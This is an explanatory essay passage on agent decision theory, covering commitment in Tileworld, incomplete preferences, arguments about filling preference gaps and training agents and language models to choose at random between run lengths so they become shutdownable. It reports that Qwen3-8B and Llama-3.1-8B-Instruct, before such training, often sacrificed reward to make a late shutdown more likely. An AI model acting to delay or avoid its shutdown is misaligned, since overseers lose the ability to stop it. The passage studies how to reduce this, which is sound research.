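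An agent that filters its options will sometimes miss a better one, but it may do better overall because deliberation takes time and the world may change in the meantime. Pollack tested this in Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent carries tiles to holes while objects appear and disappear. Kinny and Georgeff had shown in 1991 that filtering can work in a simpler version of Tileworld. In Pollack's version, the agent also had to keep itself supplied with fuel, could stockpile tiles, and earned more for a tile whose shape matched the hole.

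She compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, running 51 trials of 80,000 clock ticks for each combination. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before completing a plan. The least committed one stopped to consider every change it noticed. The table compares these two at eight of the rates. The t statistic is the difference between their average scores divided by its standard error, so a value above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance.

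| Rate of change in the world | t statistic in favour of commitment |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 7.0 |
| 30 | 4.9 |
| 40 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 2.3 |
| 60 | 0.7 |

The committed agent's advantage was never enormous, and it rose with the rate of change, peaked and then fell. Pollack explains that when the world changes slowly, an agent usually has time to think, so the committed agent saves little by thinking less. As the world speeds up, the saving grows, but so does the loss from ignoring a good opportunity, because the agent can complete only a small share of the tasks. In the fastest world, both agents did very badly. She also found that beyond a certain point, making an agent more committed no longer improved its score.

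Within the range she tested, the most committed agent never did worse on average than the least committed one. That need not hold where thinking takes less time or mistakes last longer. Suppose an agent checks its plan every n steps, each check takes c steps, and at every step there is a small probability h that the plan stops making sense. The agent then wastes the steps until its next check, about n/2 on average. For each step of work it loses roughly:

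c/n + hn/2

This is smallest when n = √(2c/h). If a check takes two steps, the agent should check about every 20 steps when plans go wrong at 1% of steps, and about every 200 when they go wrong at 0.01%.

For a language model agent, c may be close to zero, because files usually don't change while the model is thinking and a harness that counts actions doesn't count reasoning. The main benefit of commitment in Tileworld then disappears, and under the formula, the agent should reconsider all the time.

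But reconsidering can also cause needless reversals. If each check has a 5% chance of causing one that wastes 40 steps, it wastes two steps on average even if the thinking takes no time, and the agent should again check only every 20 steps or so. The best degree of commitment therefore depends on the agent's reliability as well as on the environment. An agent with stable preferences could safely reconsider at every step, but one that often reverses needlessly is better off sticking to its plan.

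This makes commitment and stability substitutes, so whichever an agent learns first weakens the pressure to learn the other. Suppose an agent reconsiders its choice at each of the 40 steps in an episode, with a 5% chance of reversing it each time. About 87% of its episodes will contain a reversal. If it learns to reconsider only four times, about 19% will. Training then has far fewer reversals to penalise, although the agent's ranking of its options is no more stable.

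### Options that the agent doesn't rank

An agent may also have no ranking of A and B to keep stable, in which case its preferences are incomplete. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at MIT, distinguishes this from regarding the two as equally good. Suppose A is faster, B is more reliable, and the agent prefers neither. If it regards them as equally good, making A slightly faster should make it prefer A. If it can't compare speed with reliability, it may still prefer neither after that improvement.

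An agent with a gap in its preferences seems likely to undo its work. A− is the state in which the agent has restored A but has 26 fewer steps left. The agent prefers A to A−, but it ranks neither of them against B. It can therefore switch from A to B at step 5, and later from B to A−, without going against its preferences. If it does both, it ends up with something worse than it started with.

Thornley points out that the agent can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one it turned down earlier. By the time it could take A−, it has already turned down A, so it keeps B. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred A− to B.

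The same holds in general for an agent that knows which choices are coming and whose preferences are transitive, meaning that if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it also prefers X to Z. Suppose the rule excludes X because the agent turned down something better, W. The rule can't then leave the agent with Y, which it likes less than X, because the agent also prefers W to Y, so the rule excludes Y too. An agent that looks ahead also won't enter a stage where every remaining option is worse than something it gave up to get there.

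*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops this into a more general rule. At each point, the agent takes the plans it now finds acceptable, rules out any that were worse than another of them from an earlier point of view, and picks any of the rest. The paper proves that naive and sophisticated agents who follow this rule avoid sure losses when they know what their actions will lead to. Under uncertainty, the result for naive agents also requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards, but sophisticated agents don't need this condition. A resolute agent avoids sure losses just by sticking to a plan that was acceptable at the start.

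Such an agent could still fill in the gaps in its preferences over time, until it behaved as if it ranked everything. The essay's example is a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in different directions. Once the mule has set off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't show that it prefers hay, because it picked a direction arbitrarily and kept walking. When the agent meets options it had never thought of, its earlier choices can fill in some gaps, but the essay proves a permanent limit to this in the cases without chance events that it analyses.

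So an agent can avoid undoing its work throughout an episode without ranking the options involved, but it needs a record of what it turned down. If the harness drops that record, the agent at B no longer has the information that A− is worse than something it gave up, and it may switch to A−.

### The case for filling the gaps

Wentworth and Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that gaps are unstable because an agent can gain by committing itself to fill them. They picture an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members can each veto a change. In their example, the members are John and David, who share a pizza. Leaving out the best and worst toppings, their utilities are:

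| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose that half the time they have mushroom and could swap it for anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and could swap it for pepperoni. With the vetoes they never swap, so David averages 2 and John 1.5. If they agree beforehand to give up both vetoes, they get anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, so David averages 2.5 and John 2.

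If the second kind of offer is more common, David may lose by giving up his veto every time. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is a random contract. Suppose they start with mushroom a quarter of the time and anchovy three quarters of the time. John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with probability one third. They then have anchovy as often as before, and pepperoni replaces mushroom. David's average rises from 2.5 to 2.75 and John's from 1.25 to 1.5. After drawing the random number, the committee acts as if it had a complete ranking.

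Wentworth and Lorell say their argument isn't fully rigorous. For one thing, the committee looks ahead when it signs the contract but not when it trades. They suggest this could make sense if something else shapes the preferences beforehand, such as a designer, evolution or stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a neural network's parameters. Reinforcement learning is close to that situation, so this is the strongest reply to Thornley here.

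Thornley argues in a comment that *Why Not Subagents?* considers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, a shortsighted rule under which any subagent can veto a trade. An agent with no preference between mushroom and anchovy, or between anchovy and pepperoni, can instead follow a policy of accepting both trades. It then gets the same pizzas as an agent with a completed ranking, without ranking anchovy above mushroom.

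Thornley's answer rebuts the claim that gaps must lead to losses, but it doesn't show that training would leave the gaps in place. If the return were the sum of the two utilities, mushroom would earn 3, anchovy 4 and pepperoni 5, and training would push the agent to accept both trades every time. Training tends to produce choices that fit the reward's ranking of the options. But if two options earn the same reward, as when both libraries pass the tests, the agent gains nothing by ranking them, even on Wentworth and Lorell's argument.

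### Agents trained to choose at random

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained agents to have gaps in their preferences. They wanted an agent that doesn't resist being switched off, because it has no preference between running for a longer or a shorter time. The experiments also test whether an agent can pursue a goal well within an episode while choosing at random between kinds of episode.

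They define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses each. In one of their small grids, a run lasts four moves unless the agent steps on a button, which adds four more. The best it can do in a short run is to collect a coin worth 2, and in a long run a coin worth 3. It plays 64 runs in a row and has no memory of the earlier ones. For a coin of value c, the reward is:

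λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here i is the number of the current run, N is how often the agent has already chosen this length in the series, k is the number of available lengths, m is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length, and λ is 0.9. Suppose the first four runs were three short ones and one long one. A fifth run that collects the full m then earns 0.9^(3 − 2) = 0.9 if it is short and 0.9^(1 − 2) ≈ 1.11 if it is long. The reward encourages variety, but an agent without memory can't alternate, so its best policy is to choose each length half the time and then collect the best coin available.

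The agents learned to choose between the lengths almost evenly. The entropy of their choice was 0.99 bits, where an even split gives 1, and they collected 90% of the coin value available for the length they had chosen. For agents with an ordinary reward for coins, the entropy was 0.20 bits and the share collected was 94%. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) also explains that this share is relative to the chosen length, so an agent gets full marks for taking the coin worth 2 in a short run even though a long run would have earned it 3.

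*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with neural networks and tested them on grids they hadn't trained on. With PPO, one of two training algorithms, the agents scored 0.75 for entropy and collected 74% of the available value, while agents with the ordinary reward scored 0 and collected 67%.

A newer version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* extends this to two language models, which chose between short and long options, with a good and a bad version of each. Training reduced Qwen3-8B's probability of choosing a long option from 99.5% to 48.7%, and the model still almost never chose a bad option. In a further test, the models could give something up to make a late shutdown more likely. After training, the probability that they would do so fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The Llama model overgeneralized,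 since it also avoided influencing shutdown when doing so would have improved its score whatever the length of the run.

An agent can therefore do well within a run without a fixed preference between kinds of run. But this result required an unusual reward. Agents trained with the ordinary reward nearly always chose the same run length. Because a longer run often offered more coins, the comparison doesn't show how ordinary training affects choices between equally rewarding options.

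The experiments also provide little evidence about persistence. The language models gave a single answer to each question. The agents in the grids could see whether they had already pressed the button, so they didn't have to remember their choice to act on it. A coding agent is in a similar position when it can tell from its files which library it is using.

### From one episode to the next

If both libraries work, an agent loses no reward by using A in one episode and B in the next, so training doesn't discourage it. Cyclic preferences can survive in the same way. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but each task offers only two of the three libraries. The agent makes one choice per task, so it never completes the cycle and loses no reward. If the libraries earned different rewards, say 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.8 for C, choosing C over A would lose 0.2, and training would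 discourage it. So cycles are most likely to survive among options that earn about the same reward and are never all available in one episode.

Scoring each episode separately may also miss real waste. Suppose an agent works on the same program in a new session every day. It moves the program to B on Monday, back to A on Tuesday and to B again on Wednesday, and still finishes each day's task. The developer pays for three rewrites, but every session gets the full score. To penalise this in training, the developer would have to score the whole week as one episode.

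### Could one ranking be easier to learn?

The best argument that training produces broader coherence is that one ranking may be simpler than many separate habits. Ten libraries form 45 pairs, and an agent could learn a separate choice for each, or it could learn ten scores and always pick the library with the higher score. There are about 35 trillion ways to choose a favourite in every pair, and only about one in ten million of them fits a ranking. If neural networks tend to learn the simpler solution, they are more likely to learn the scores, which would also determine the agent's choice in pairs that never came up in training.

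Longer episodes strengthen the argument because they bring more options together. Suppose an agent's preferences cycle among three of the ten libraries. If each episode involves three libraries chosen at random, the chance that it includes all three in the cycle is less than 1%. With six libraries it is about 17%, and with nine it is 70%. When an episode includes the whole cycle, the agent can go round it and lose time, which training can then penalise.

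The rule "carry on with whatever you are doing" would also avoid that loss, and it is simpler than a ranking because it covers all ten libraries without scores. Language models already have a similar tendency, which was strong enough in the inherited-drift experiments that several models continued another model's mistakes. On ordinary tasks with a complete log, the habit looks easier to learn than the ranking.

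The comparison changes when the log is incomplete. Suppose the harness deletes the agent's history in the middle of a rewrite. The agent finds half its files using A and half using B, and can't tell which way the work was going. It can't rely on inertia, or on a commitment or random choice it has forgotten. But an agent that ranks B above A every time it looks at the program will continue converting files from A to B. Training with frequent memory loss should therefore favour a stable ranking more strongly than training with a full log, unless the agent learns to leave itself notes.

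A researcher could test this by training two copies of a model on the same coding tasks with a tight step limit. One copy would keep its full log, while the other would regularly lose its history and have no place to store notes. After training, both would get a full log, and the researcher would measure three things:

- **Within an episode:** whether the agent makes the same choice between finished programs at different steps, and whether it still does so after the researcher edits the log to show work on the other library.
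- **Across episodes:** whether it picks the same library in 30 fresh attempts at a new task.
- **For pairs that never met in training:** whether an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

For the last measurement, the training tasks would pair A with B and B with C, but never A with C. If the agent had learned separate habits, it should pick A over C about half the time. With 100 sets of three, that would be 50 consistent choices, give or take five, so 70 would be clear evidence of something more general. The researcher would have to invent the libraries, because a model may already have consistent preferences among real ones. The libraries would also have to be equally good, so that the agent couldn't learn a ranking from the reward itself.

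If the agent's choices were stable within an episode but followed the edited log, training would have produced inertia. If they stayed the same after the edit but varied between fresh attempts, the agent would have a preference that lasts for one episode. If the copy that lost its history did better than the other copy on all three measurements, memory loss during training would have helped the agent learn a ranking that it carries from task to task.
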